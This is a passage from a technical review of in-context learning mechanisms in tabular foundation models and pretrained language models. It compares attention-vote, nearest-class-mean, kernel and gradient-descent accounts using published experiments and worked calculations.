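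The intervention was still essential, because a head can concentrate its attention without affecting the output. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, showed this in TabPFN-2.5, whose regression version has 18 layers with three heads for attention between columns. They removed these heads one at a time on two synthetic tasks. On the task $y = ab + c$, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention. Removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect that either of the other two heads had at any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. On the second task, the square of a sum of 50 inputs, the same head mattered most near the end of the network. Two synthetic tasks are too few to establish what each head does in general, and the study did not cover attention between rows,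 where the vote takes place.

#### Where the vote fits less well

The weighted vote matches the model best when there are few classes. Their correlation averaged 0.93 for two classes, 0.88 for three to eight, and 0.80 for ten. Biloš and colleagues attribute the part of the model's behavior that the vote doesn't capture to the MLPs in the last three layers.

The vote's mean accuracy is 0.804, five points below the model's, so on average it misses the three-point limit. The researchers still count the vote as faithful because it meets the correlation and accuracy thresholds on 40 of the 49 individual datasets. Its probabilities are also much less well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the model.

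Averaging the six heads equally may be part of the problem. On a dataset of liver patients, one head's vote had a correlation of −0.62 with the model's output, while two others had correlations of 0.98 or more. Later layers may subtract the negatively correlated vote, as negative heads do in regression, but nobody has tested this.

Mitra's best rule is also a vote at layer 9. Its probabilities had the same average correlation with the model's, 0.89, but its accuracy was 0.815, a gap of 4.5 points. The researchers say this vote does not fully meet their standard, although the gap is smaller than TabPFNv2's. They suggest that Mitra's attention between columns moves label information before the vote, which a rule based only on attention between rows would miss.

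### TabICLv2: the nearest class mean

The vote fails for TabICLv2, with an accuracy of only 0.47 even in the layer with the most concentrated attention. A *nearest-class-mean* rule works much better. It averages the final-layer vectors of the examples in each class and assigns the query to the class whose mean is nearest. This rule had an accuracy of 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the model, and chose the same class as the model for 92% of queries.

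Although it uses distances, the rule is linear in the query's vector. Let $h_i$ and $h_q$ be the final vectors of example $i$ and the query, and let $\mu_c$ be the mean for class $c$. Expanding the square gives

$$-\|h_q-\mu_c\|^2=-\|h_q\|^2+2\mu_c^\top h_q-\|\mu_c\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class and cancels in any comparison. With two classes, the margin is therefore

$$s=2(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top h_q-\|\mu_+\|^2+\|\mu_-\|^2,$$

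a linear function of $h_q$ plus an offset. The boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two means. If a classifier computes its probabilities from plain distances rather than squared ones, the boundary is the same but the margin is no longer linear.

Writing each mean as a sum over its examples turns the linear part into a weighted sum of labels:

$$2(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top h_q=\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{2}{n_i}\,y_i\,h_i^\top h_q,$$

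where $n_i$ is the number of examples in the same class as example $i$. If both classes have $n/2$ examples and their means have the same length, the offset disappears and every weight is $4/n$. The margin is then exactly linear attention over the final vectors, or the linear reading with $M=\frac4n I$.

Both conditions matter. If the class means are 3 and 1 in one dimension, a query at 1.8 is nearer to the second mean, and the nearest-class-mean rule gives a margin of $-0.8$. Linear attention leaves out the offset of $-8$ and gives $+7.2$, so it predicts the wrong class.

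Unequal class sizes cause a different error. Suppose nine positive examples have the mean $(1,0)$, three negative ones have the mean $(0,1)$, and the query is $(0.4,0.6)$. The query is nearer to the negative mean. But the plain sum $\sum_i y_i h_i$ is $(9,-3)$, and its product with the query is $+1.8$, which puts the query in the positive class.

Centring the vectors corrects the second error. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

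$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,(h_i-\bar h)=\frac{2n_+n_-}{n^2}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

which always points from one class mean to the other. In the example, the centred sum gives a negative score, as it should. This is the sum that a pair of opposite softmax heads computes when its scores are small. The first-order expansion of a single head contains it too, but also includes the mean term, which favours the larger class.

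The offset may matter little in practice for TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the means and has no offset. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy at every layer, as expected if the class means have similar lengths.

#### What is linear here

The rule is linear only in the vectors that TabICLv2 produces through a long nonlinear computation. Those vectors depend on the whole table, including the labels, so deleting one example changes the vectors of the query and the other examples as well as removing a term from the sum. The examples' effects on the prediction therefore need not be additive, contrary to the linear reading, and the boundary between classes need not be linear in the original columns.

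Much of the class structure is already present in the row vectors that enter the 12 main layers, where a linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.81. Those layers make the classes more compact, which raises the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule from 0.735 on the same row vectors to 0.854 at the end. This effect seems to be spread across the layers, since making attention uniform in any one layer or any two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by at most about four points on average, but doing so in all 12 lowered it by 29.

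Balef and colleagues found a similar trend in six tabular models, including TabPFNv2 and the first TabICL. Through the layers, vectors from the same class became more similar to each other relative to vectors from different classes, though with some fluctuations. This resembles the process that Lutz and colleagues extracted from small classifiers, in which examples of a class move together and the query moves with them. Once they have moved close enough, many simple rules would classify the query correctly.

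The accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule is therefore weak evidence that TabICLv2 uses a linear readout. A nonlinear vote among the five nearest examples in the final layer had an accuracy of 0.856 and agreed with the model slightly more often than that rule did, on 94% of queries.

The rule's probabilities are also a problem, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for the model. Most of this gap must be underconfidence, because a rule that is right 85% of the time has little room to be overconfident. A fitted scale factor might close much of the gap, but the researchers used the distances without fitting. For TabICLv2, they mainly established which class the rule chooses, whereas the linear reading is a claim about the size of the margin.

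### Exchanging the rules

If the three models had arrived at the same solution, a rule that suits one should suit the others. Biloš and colleagues applied each rule to each model and also fitted a new linear classifier to the final vectors:

| Model | Own output | Attention vote | Five nearest examples | Nearest class mean | Fitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
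| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

TabPFNv2 loses 33 points under the nearest-class-mean rule, and TabICLv2 loses 40 under the attention vote. Yet the two models choose the same class for 93% of queries, so models with quite different internal representations can make nearly identical predictions.

The result for TabPFNv2 partly reflects the choice of layer. A linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.80 on the vectors from layer 10 but only 0.60 on those from layer 11, the last. The last layer apparently rearranges the vectors to suit the model's own output network. The comparison therefore shows only that TabPFNv2's last layer is unsuited to a linear rule.

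#### Predicting failures

The researchers present the rules as descriptions of behaviour, not of internal computation, so it is important to test whether the rules predict failures. They did this by corrupting 24 datasets in eight ways, two of which targeted the rules directly. *Hub poisoning* flips the labels of the most central 15% of examples, which should mislead any vote among neighbours. *Rank warping* replaces each value with its rank in its column, which destroys the distances between values.

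For comparison, they ran the same tests on two conventional methods fitted to each corrupted table: a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Corruption | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Rank warping | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −7.6 |

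Biloš and colleagues emphasise that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more than the neural network did. However, XGBoost, which neither votes among neighbours nor computes distances to class means, lost more than any of the foundation models under hub poisoning and about as much as TabPFNv2 under rank warping. The foundation models did fail as the rules predict, but because XGBoost failed too, these failures don't confirm the rules. Mitra withstood rank warping because it already converts its inputs to quantiles.

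### Numerical targets

The two models differ more in regression than in classification. The vote still describes TabPFNv2 quite well, and its correlation with the model's predictions averaged 0.89 on nine of ten regression datasets. The model learned nothing on the tenth, which concerns forest fires. TabPFNv2's attention was less concentrated than in classification, with a largest weight of about 0.26, presumably because averaging over more rows reduces the noise in a numerical target. Making the attention uniform also did less damage than in classification, lowering the share of variance the model explained from 0.79 to 0.59.

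No linear rule worked for TabICLv2's regression model. The model explained 80% of the variance, but a linear regression on its internal vectors explained at most about 6% at any layer, and at the last layer the linear regression did worse than always predicting the average. The average target of the ten nearest examples in the final layer had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's predictions, so nearby vectors tend to have similar targets. The regression model evidently arranges its vectors along a curved path that its final MLP can decode. Classification doesn't require such a path because separate clusters are enough.

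### Building the vote into the model

Miftachov and colleagues made the vote explicit instead of looking for one in a finished model. Their *KernelICL* replaces TabICL's final MLP with a kernel average of the support set's labels. With the Gaussian kernel, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|h_q-h_i\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\|h_q-h_j\|^2}},$$

where the $h$ vectors come from the rest of the network and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Two other versions use the exponential of a dot product, as attention does, or give equal weight to the $k$ nearest examples.

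A row must have the same vector whether it is an example or a query, or the distances between rows aren't meaningful. TabICL treats examples and queries differently, so KernelICL also runs every example through the network as if it were a query. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model on synthetic tables.

On 55 datasets with two classes, the three versions had accuracies of 82.8% to 82.9%. A control model with an ordinary MLP and the same fine-tuning had 82.9%, and a single original TabICL had 83.1%. Using an explicit vote therefore barely lowers accuracy, at least when the network can adapt its vectors to it.

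These votes are much less concentrated than TabPFNv2's. Miftachov and colleagues measured the spread with *perplexity*, the number of equally weighted examples that would have the same entropy. The Gaussian version's perplexity averaged 29% of the support set. In a balanced two-class table, a vote divided evenly among all the examples of one class would have a perplexity of 50%, so KernelICL is closer to averaging over a class than to retrieving a few similar rows.

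The vote was made explicit so that a person could check it, but such a broad vote is hard to check. Limiting it to the five nearest examples reduced accuracy to 81.3%. In a case study on diabetes, the five nearest examples were especially similar to the query in glucose and body mass index, two main risk factors. This suggests that the learned distances are at least medically sensible.

### What happens before the readout

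A short list of weights can make the network look simpler than it is, because most of the computation happens before the weights are produced. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for intermediate results in TabPFNv2 on tables where the target was $ab + c$. A linear probe could recover the product $ab$ from the middle layers and the final answer from layer 5, while the model's own output layer could decode the answer only from about layer 8. A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. Still, the result at layer 5 suggests that the model begins computing the query's target before the vote at layer 9.

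They also trained probes to recover the coefficients of linear tasks. A probe trained across separate tables failed, but one trained within a single combined table succeeded, so the model seems to encode the same quantity differently for each table. If so, a fixed matrix $M$ could describe the comparison between final vectors, but no fixed matrix would describe how the model turns the original columns into those vectors.

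#### Labels change the weights

In both readings, the inputs determine each example's weight and the labels supply only the values. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested this in five public tabular models. They measured each label's influence as the derivative of the prediction with respect to that label, and checked whether this influence changes when another label changes. If the weights don't depend on the labels, the influence stays constant and the second derivatives should be zero.

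The obvious version of this test can give a false alarm. The software first rescales the labels so that they have mean zero and a fixed sum of squares, $r^2$. A network could therefore compute

$$b+\sum_i a_i y_i+q\Big(\sum_i y_i^2-r^2\Big).$$

The last term is zero for every set of labels the network will receive, so its predictions always use the fixed weights $a_i$. But the second derivative with respect to each label is $2q$, which wrongly suggests that the weights vary.

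Nguyen and colleagues solved this by considering only label changes that preserve the mean and, to first order, the sum of squares. They proved that under these changes, a model with fixed weights can show only curvature that is equal in all directions. They subtracted this part, so any curvature that remains rules out fixed weights. A second test also removes curvature that could arise if the model transformed each label separately, for instance by limiting extreme values.

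All five models failed both tests, so changing one label changes the weights of the others. Untrained copies of the networks showed far less of this interaction, so it comes mostly from training. Holding the attention scores fixed while taking derivatives removed most of it. The labels evidently affect the keys or queries as well as the values, so flipping a label does more than reverse the sign of one term.

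Nguyen and colleagues point out that the same objection applies to KernelICL. Its final step is a weighted average of labels, but the vectors that determine the weights already depend on those labels.

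## Pretrained language models compared with gradient descent and with kernel regression

Training a language model on ordinary text does not necessarily produce the small attention scores that make softmax attention nearly linear. Measurements on one small model suggest that its attention heads are usually far from linear.

### Approximation errors in real heads

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, measured how well forms of attention that need less compute reproduce the outputs of attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They recorded the query, key and value vectors of all 42 heads in three layers on Wikipedia texts of 4,096 tokens, then replaced only the softmax. They divided the squared error of the output by the squared length of the true output, so a replacement that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

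In a separate experiment, they replaced the softmax in 18 of the model's 24 layers, briefly fine-tuned the modified model, and measured its perplexity on text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

| Replacement for the softmax | Error before the output matrix | Error after it | Perplexity after fine-tuning |
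|---|---|---|---|
| Performer (random features) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 37.0 |
| SpectraFormer (structured random features) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 34.8 |
| TaylorShift (fixed quadratic polynomial) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 39.5 |
| DiJiang (cosine-transform features) | 0.47 | 0.63 | 36.1 |
| Quadratic polynomial fitted to each head | 0.43 | 0.60 | 27.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |

The fitted quadratic is Sun and colleagues' own method. None of the replacements is the first-order expansion, but that expansion is unlikely to do well, since it has fixed coefficients and no quadratic term, and even the fitted quadratic has an error of 0.43. The study did not measure the error of the mean term alone, which would be useful to know.

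Much of the error came from a few coordinates. An attention score in this model is a sum over 64 coordinates of the query and key vectors, and in one head two of them contributed nearly half of the total size. Approximating only the largest coordinates in each head, about 5.5% of all coordinates, produced between 38% and 65% of the full error, depending on the method. The same procedure on random Gaussian vectors produced 5% to 19%.

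These errors do not show whether the heads are linear when they compare labelled examples. A large coordinate does not change the relative weights of the examples if it adds the same amount to all their scores. A head could therefore be strongly nonlinear over a whole text and nearly linear among the label tokens of a prompt. Testing this would require repeating the measurement on prompts with labelled examples.

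#### How many powers are enough

The number of Taylor terms a head needs depends on how sharply it focuses. Suppose a head gives half its attention to one position and divides the rest equally among the others, whose scores are all zero. The favoured position then needs a score of 2.4 if there are 12 positions, and 8.3 if there are 4,096. Replacing the exponential with its Taylor series, cut off after a given power, changes the weight of that position as follows:

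| Highest power kept | Weight among 12 positions | Weight among 4,096 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 47% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 44% |

The quadratic polynomial is also a poor approximation for strongly negative scores. At a score of −8.3, the exponential is almost zero but the polynomial is 27, so a position that should get almost no weight gets far more than one with a score of zero.

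Mongaras and Larson trained language models with this truncated attention. As they added powers, the training loss moved smoothly from that of linear attention to that of softmax, and with powers up to the tenth the difference from softmax was negligible. With texts of 1,024 tokens, as in their experiments, a position that should get half the attention would get about 48% with ten powers, so the negligible difference in loss is about what the calculation suggests.

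They also added higher powers to existing variants of linear attention that transform the queries and keys separately, for instance by setting negative entries to zero. This improved the variants, but they never quite matched softmax attention. A variant based on cosine similarity gained nothing, probably because its scores never exceed 1, so their higher powers contribute little.

All these models used truncated attention from the start of training, so their weights could adapt to it. The heads of a finished model cannot adapt this way, so ten powers may not be enough for them.

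### Examples as weight updates

The best-known argument that pretrained language models learn by gradient descent came before these measurements and relies on the linear form. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, removed the softmax from the attention formula "for ease of qualitative analysis". Let $X$ contain the vectors of the query's tokens and $X'$ those of the examples' tokens. A head without the softmax then turns a query vector $q$ into

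$$\big(W_VX(W_KX)^\top + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top\big)\,q = (W_0+\Delta W)\,q.$$

Without any examples, the head would apply the matrix $W_0$, and the examples add $\Delta W$ to it. By the duality between linear attention and gradient descent, $\Delta W$ has the form of a weight update in which the value vectors take the place of error signals. Dai and colleagues therefore called the value vectors "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

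The algebra alone is weak support for this description, because every sum of products of value and key vectors has this form, whether or not the value vectors are the gradient of any sensible loss. Dai and colleagues also acknowledged that the mechanism of real attention may be more complicated.

Their main evidence was therefore experimental. They used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six datasets: three of sentiment (SST2, SST5 and MR), one that separates subjective from objective sentences (Subj), one of news topics (AGNews) and one of logical inference (CB). For in-context learning, each prompt contained up to 32 examples. For fine-tuning, the same examples updated the key and value matrices one at a time, in a single pass and in the same order. The researchers then compared the two procedures in four ways:

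| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 86% | 89% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores within the query | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples' tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 for random weights |

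A correction here is a query that the model answered incorrectly without examples but correctly after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to attend to, so the researchers computed the rank correlation using the dot products between the test token's query vector and those of the training tokens.

The share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also gets right is less impressive than it looks, because any accurate classifier would get a high share of them right. On SST2, the smaller model's in-context accuracy was 92.7% on all queries and 91.8% on those that fine-tuning corrected. Across the six datasets, in-context accuracy was higher on the corrected queries (86%) than on all queries (76%), but that may only mean that fine-tuning tends to correct easy queries.

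The other similarities are clearly above their baselines but small. A cosine of 0.19 means less than 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the other. A rank correlation of 0.2 means the two procedures rank a pair of tokens the same way about 60% of the time. On average, in-context learning was also about ten percentage points more accurate than fine-tuning, so the two procedures were far from interchangeable.

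Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new form of attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step, so they added a decaying average of past value vectors to each head's output. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity slightly, from 15.14 to 15.02 on texts of 1,024 tokens, and raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They note that the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which was already known to help language models. That could explain the improvement even if the models do not perform gradient descent.

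### Objections based on LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) rejected the analogy in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, first circulated in 2023. They pointed out that researchers had trained the regression transformers directly on in-context tasks, while language models learn in context as a by-product of being trained to predict text. A proof that some weights implement gradient descent does not establish that pretraining produces them.

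In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key and query matrices copy the input and delete everything else. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero. LLaMA's own key and query matrices have a far smaller share of entries near zero.

This comparison is weaker than it seems because the number of zeros depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the coordinates makes the zero entries of the constructed matrices nonzero without changing any output. The weights of Lutz and colleagues' small classifiers were hard to interpret for a similar reason. A fairer test would compare the products of the matrices, as von Oswald and colleagues did after correcting for scale.

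Shen and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining. The weights changed steadily while in-context accuracy hardly changed. Many different sets of weights can therefore implement the same computation for in-context learning.

#### Order

Batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all examples before each step, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its result, but it does affect in-context learning. Across ten orderings of eight news examples, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than those of the fine-tuned models.

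This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent or with the plain sum of the linear reading. It does not rule out Dai and colleagues' version, in which fine-tuning processes the examples one at a time and so depends on their order. Shen and colleagues tested such methods and again found them less sensitive to order than in-context learning. However, sensitivity declined with training, and they trained for up to 200 passes and first evaluated the models after 20. Training for a single pass, as Dai and colleagues did, might be much more sensitive to order. An order-free computation may also be only one part of the model, since language models contain heads that correct for order.

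#### Output probabilities

Shen and colleagues then compared the outputs directly, using one to eight examples from each of four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, in case in-context learning performs gradient descent in only a small part of the network. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens in-context learning and fine-tuning had in common. In-context learning and any fine-tuned model had fewer of these tokens in common than two runs of in-context learning with the same examples in different orders.

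Most pairs of fine-tuned models with different learning rates or amounts of training also had little overlap. If two runs of gradient descent rarely resemble each other by this measure, a low resemblance to in-context learning is only moderate evidence that in-context learning does not work by gradient descent.

Overfitting makes the comparison harder to interpret. LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 36% to 49%, depending on the dataset, after fine-tuning on eight examples, and 65% to 75% after fine-tuning on 512. Many passes over eight examples poorly approximate the single small update that the linear form suggests.

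Dai et al. and Shen et al. both fine-tuned the language model itself. Regression transformers instead take a gradient step on a small linear model that exists only in their activations, and neither group tested this kind of gradient descent. LLaMA could perform it and still behave very differently from a fine-tuned copy of itself.

### Similar scores in untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) pointed out this difference in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They also re-examined Dai and colleagues' measurements on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems in two of the measures.

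Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before computing how much it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and that in-context learning and fine-tuning add random vectors $r$ and $r'$ of length $\sqrt3$. In many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are almost perpendicular, so the new outputs both have length 2. After scaling, the changes are $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine is 0.25 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. This is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the measured cosine fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

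The measure for attention scores compared the scores themselves rather than the changes in them, so a fine-tuned model rated higher if it stayed close to its starting point. To correct this, Deutch and colleagues first subtracted the scores computed on the prompt without examples.

They then applied the corrected measures to models that could not have learned to learn from examples. One had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers. The averages over five of the six datasets are:

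| Model and procedure | Cosine of changes in attention output | Cosine of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Trained model, layer-by-layer fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The architecture and the shared example text are enough to produce the similarity in attention outputs, so it is not evidence of anything the model learned. The similarity in attention scores is more likely to reflect learning, mostly because of SST5, where the trained model had a cosine of 0.31 and the random one 0.05. On MR and CB, the trained model did no better than the random one.

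#### A repaired form of gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason why the two procedures should differ. During in-context learning, a layer's output can depend only on earlier layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, backpropagation computes each layer's gradient starting from the end of the network, so the gradient also depends on every later layer.

Their repaired procedure updates each layer using only the information available at that layer. It applies the model's final readout to the layer's attention output, compares the resulting prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts only that layer before moving to the next token.

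Both cosines rose, as the last row of the table shows, and the cosine for attention scores was higher than in the untrained models on all five datasets. On AGNews, the dataset missing from the table, the repaired procedure did worse than ordinary fine-tuning by both measures.

This partly restores support for the idea that in-context learning resembles local weight updates. But Deutch and colleagues did not report the repaired procedure's scores on untrained models, the control that had undermined the original result. The repaired procedure also makes larger updates, and they could not rule out that this explains the improvement. Even the improved cosine is only 0.17, which means that about 3% of either vector's squared length lies along the other's direction.

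### Language models as kernel regression

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models take a weighted vote among the labels in the prompt. They supported this with a theorem about ideal prediction and with measurements on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

#### The theorem

The theorem assumes that training text comes from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. It also assumes that each task has its own starting state, that the marker between examples returns the process to a starting state, and that the tasks differ enough to be identified from the examples.

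A text $x$ changes what a reader should believe about the hidden state. A matrix $T_x$ describes this change, and Han and colleagues define the similarity between two inputs as

$$K(x,x') = \mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(T_{x'}),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. If we weight the examples' vectors by their similarity to the query, $\Sigma^{-1}$ cancels the covariance, and the average is the query's own vector. Label probabilities are linear in these vectors, so the same weights turn the examples' labels into the query's label probabilities.

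As the number of examples $n$ grows, the weighted vote approaches the best possible prediction. The random part of the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Another part of the error stays constant and depends on how much the task's inputs differ from the training text.

The similarity is bilinear in the vectors $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$ and can be negative, although Han and colleagues present this as kernel regression. The proof also divides by $n$ instead of by the sum of the similarities. Its formula is therefore the linear reading with $M=\Sigma^{-1}/n$, which has the same form as the preconditioned gradient step that linear heads learn in regression. The theorem supports the linear reading at least as well as it supports a softmax vote.

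The result also concerns ideal prediction, not transformers. Han and colleagues call the correspondence with attention a loose analogy and note that infinitely many other formulas would give the same predictions.

#### Rebuilding predictions from one head

The experiments test real softmax attention in GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each. For every head, the researchers took the largest attention weight within each example as that example's weight, added up the weights for each label, and predicted the label with the highest total.

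On SST2, several heads in layers 16 to 21 reproduced the model's predictions well. The best, head 10 of layer 17, matched the model's label on 89.2% of queries and the correct label on 86.4%, while the model itself was correct on 89.6%. If their mistakes were independent, the head and the model would agree on about 79% of queries, so they must share many mistakes. Choosing the best of 448 heads cannot explain this agreement either, because if all the heads gave random answers, the best would agree with the model only a few percentage points more than half the time.

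The results were weaker on other tasks. With the best head for each task, the reported accuracy was 84% on film reviews, between 73% and 77% on three tasks about tweets, and 63% on MNLI, a logical inference task with three labels. With a single head for all tasks, accuracy fell to 71% on the film reviews and to 64% on one of the tweet tasks.

Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. One table gives GPT-J's accuracy on SST2 as 80.5% instead of 89.6%. The same table reports 97.4% accuracy on MNLI for a vote from a single head, but the model itself reached 38.3%, so an error seems likely.

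Further measurements fit the idea of a vote. Much of the attention to the examples was on their label tokens. Linear probes on the value vectors at those tokens could recover the label, and probes on the key vectors could recover the model's own next-token prediction for the example's input. In the heads that reproduced the predictions best, attention tended to be higher for examples whose inputs, processed alone, led to similar next-token predictions, though the correlation was not strong.

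General sentence similarity did not work as a substitute for the similarity that GPT-J's heads use. Weighting the votes on SST2 with vectors from two standard sentence encoders gave accuracies of 50% and 52%, which is about chance. The heads' similarity must come from earlier layers and be much more relevant to the task.

#### Whether the vote causes the prediction

The head could also agree with the model because the model's answer influences the head's attention. Dai and colleagues' smaller GPT model labeled 70.5% of SST2 sentences correctly without any examples. GPT-J may likewise compute the query's sentiment from the query alone, and the head may then attend to labels that match it, so that the vote predicts the answer without contributing to it.

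Two further experiments could test this. One would use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model could not predict the answer without the examples. The other would flatten the head's attention to show whether the prediction depends on it, as it did for layer 9 of TabPFNv2 in Biloš and colleagues' study.

Han and colleagues note that a vote does not explain why the order of the examples matters or why language models often remain accurate when the labels are random. A vote among random labels would be right only by chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the models also rely on other cues in the prompt, so a vote would be only part of the computation.

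Even if the vote is real, the experiment does not distinguish the linear interpretation from the kernel one. It used the softmax weights and recorded only the winning label. A linear similarity between the same key and query vectors might choose the same labels, but the researchers did not test one.

### An exact gradient step for softmax attention

Dai and colleagues' argument removes the softmax, but a gradient step can also reproduce a softmax head exactly. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use the fact that the exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product between longer feature vectors, $e^{k^\top q}=\varphi(k)^\top\varphi(q)$. They then define a model $f(z)=W\varphi(z)$ and train it on one pair for each example token, with the key vector $k_i$ as input and the value vector $v_i$ as target.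 The loss is

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^\top W\varphi(k_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ is the softmax denominator. One step from starting weights $W_0$ gives

$$W_1 = W_0+\frac1D\sum_i v_i\,\varphi(k_i)^\top, \qquad f(q) = W_0\varphi(q)+\frac1D\sum_i v_i\,e^{k_i^\top q}.$$

The sum is exactly what the head copies from the examples, and $W_0$ can supply what the head copies from the query's own tokens. This holds for any weights and any input. Ren and Liu extend the approach to complete transformer layers and to stacks of attention layers.

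The loss is linear in $W$, so its gradient is the same everywhere and it has no minimum. A second step would repeat the first without correcting any errors. The learning rate cancels, so it has no effect on the result.

$D$ depends on the query, although Ren and Liu call it a constant. In the worked example with four inputs at scale 10, $D$ is 62 for the query 0.4 and 4 for the query 0. Each query therefore needs its own loss function. Dragutinović and colleagues' adaptive learning rate has the same difficulty.

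The equivalence to this gradient step holds for every softmax head, including heads with random weights and heads that copy punctuation. It therefore predicts almost nothing about any particular head, and no measurement of a head's output could contradict it. It does show that softmax attention can in principle be described as gradient descent.

The gradient-descent description yields predictions only once it specifies the training data. If $k_i$ contains an example's input and $v_i$ its label, the gradient step learns the task in the prompt. Han and colleagues' probes offer some evidence of this for GPT-J. Dragutinović and colleagues' kernel gradient step for small classifiers specifies what $k_i$ and $v_i$ contain, and trained softmax heads matched it. The match could have failed, so it is much stronger evidence than the general equivalence, although the models were trained for the task.

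### Evidence that would separate the accounts

One gradient step from zero on a linear model is the same formula as the linear reading, so no experiment on a model's predictions can separate them. A kernel vote differs from both, and so do several gradient steps. Experimenters can distinguish them by changing two examples separately and then together:

| Change to two similar examples | Linear reading or one gradient step | Kernel vote | Several gradient steps on cross-entropy |
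|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | The effects on the margin add up | They do not | They do not |
| Flip their labels | The effects add up | They add up | They do not |

The linear column assumes an undivided sum, and the kernel column assumes that the margin is proportional to the vote and that labels affect only the values. Using a refined version of the label test, Nguyen and colleagues found that labels affect more than the values in tabular models. The same could well be true of a language model, which would count against the simple forms of both the linear and the kernel reading.

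To test whether heads work in their linear range, researchers could find the heads that read the labels, replace their attention weights with the first-order expansion, and measure how much the margin changes. This would avoid the main weakness of the error measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which covered ordinary text and weighted all positions equally.

A fair comparison with gradient descent would use a small linear model rather than a fine-tuned copy of the language model. Researchers could take the language model's internal vectors for the examples and the query from one layer, fit a linear classifier to the example vectors with one or more gradient steps, and compare its margins on the query with the language model's across new prompts. A kernel vote on the same vectors would be the natural alternative to test. The comparison should use arbitrary labels, so that the language model cannot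 rely on associations from pretraining. It should also include an untrained network, since similarity scores can look meaningful without any learning.

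## How three language models retrieve labels from demonstrations

Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all trained only to predict text. They used invented labels, such as "foo" and "bar", and intervened on the models' internal activations, neither of which Han and colleagues did in their study of GPT-J. The models retrieve labels by matching classes, much as a kernel vote would. However, the strength of the result also depends on the attention sink, on whether any label repeats, and on heads that suppress the latest label.

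### One prompt, step by step

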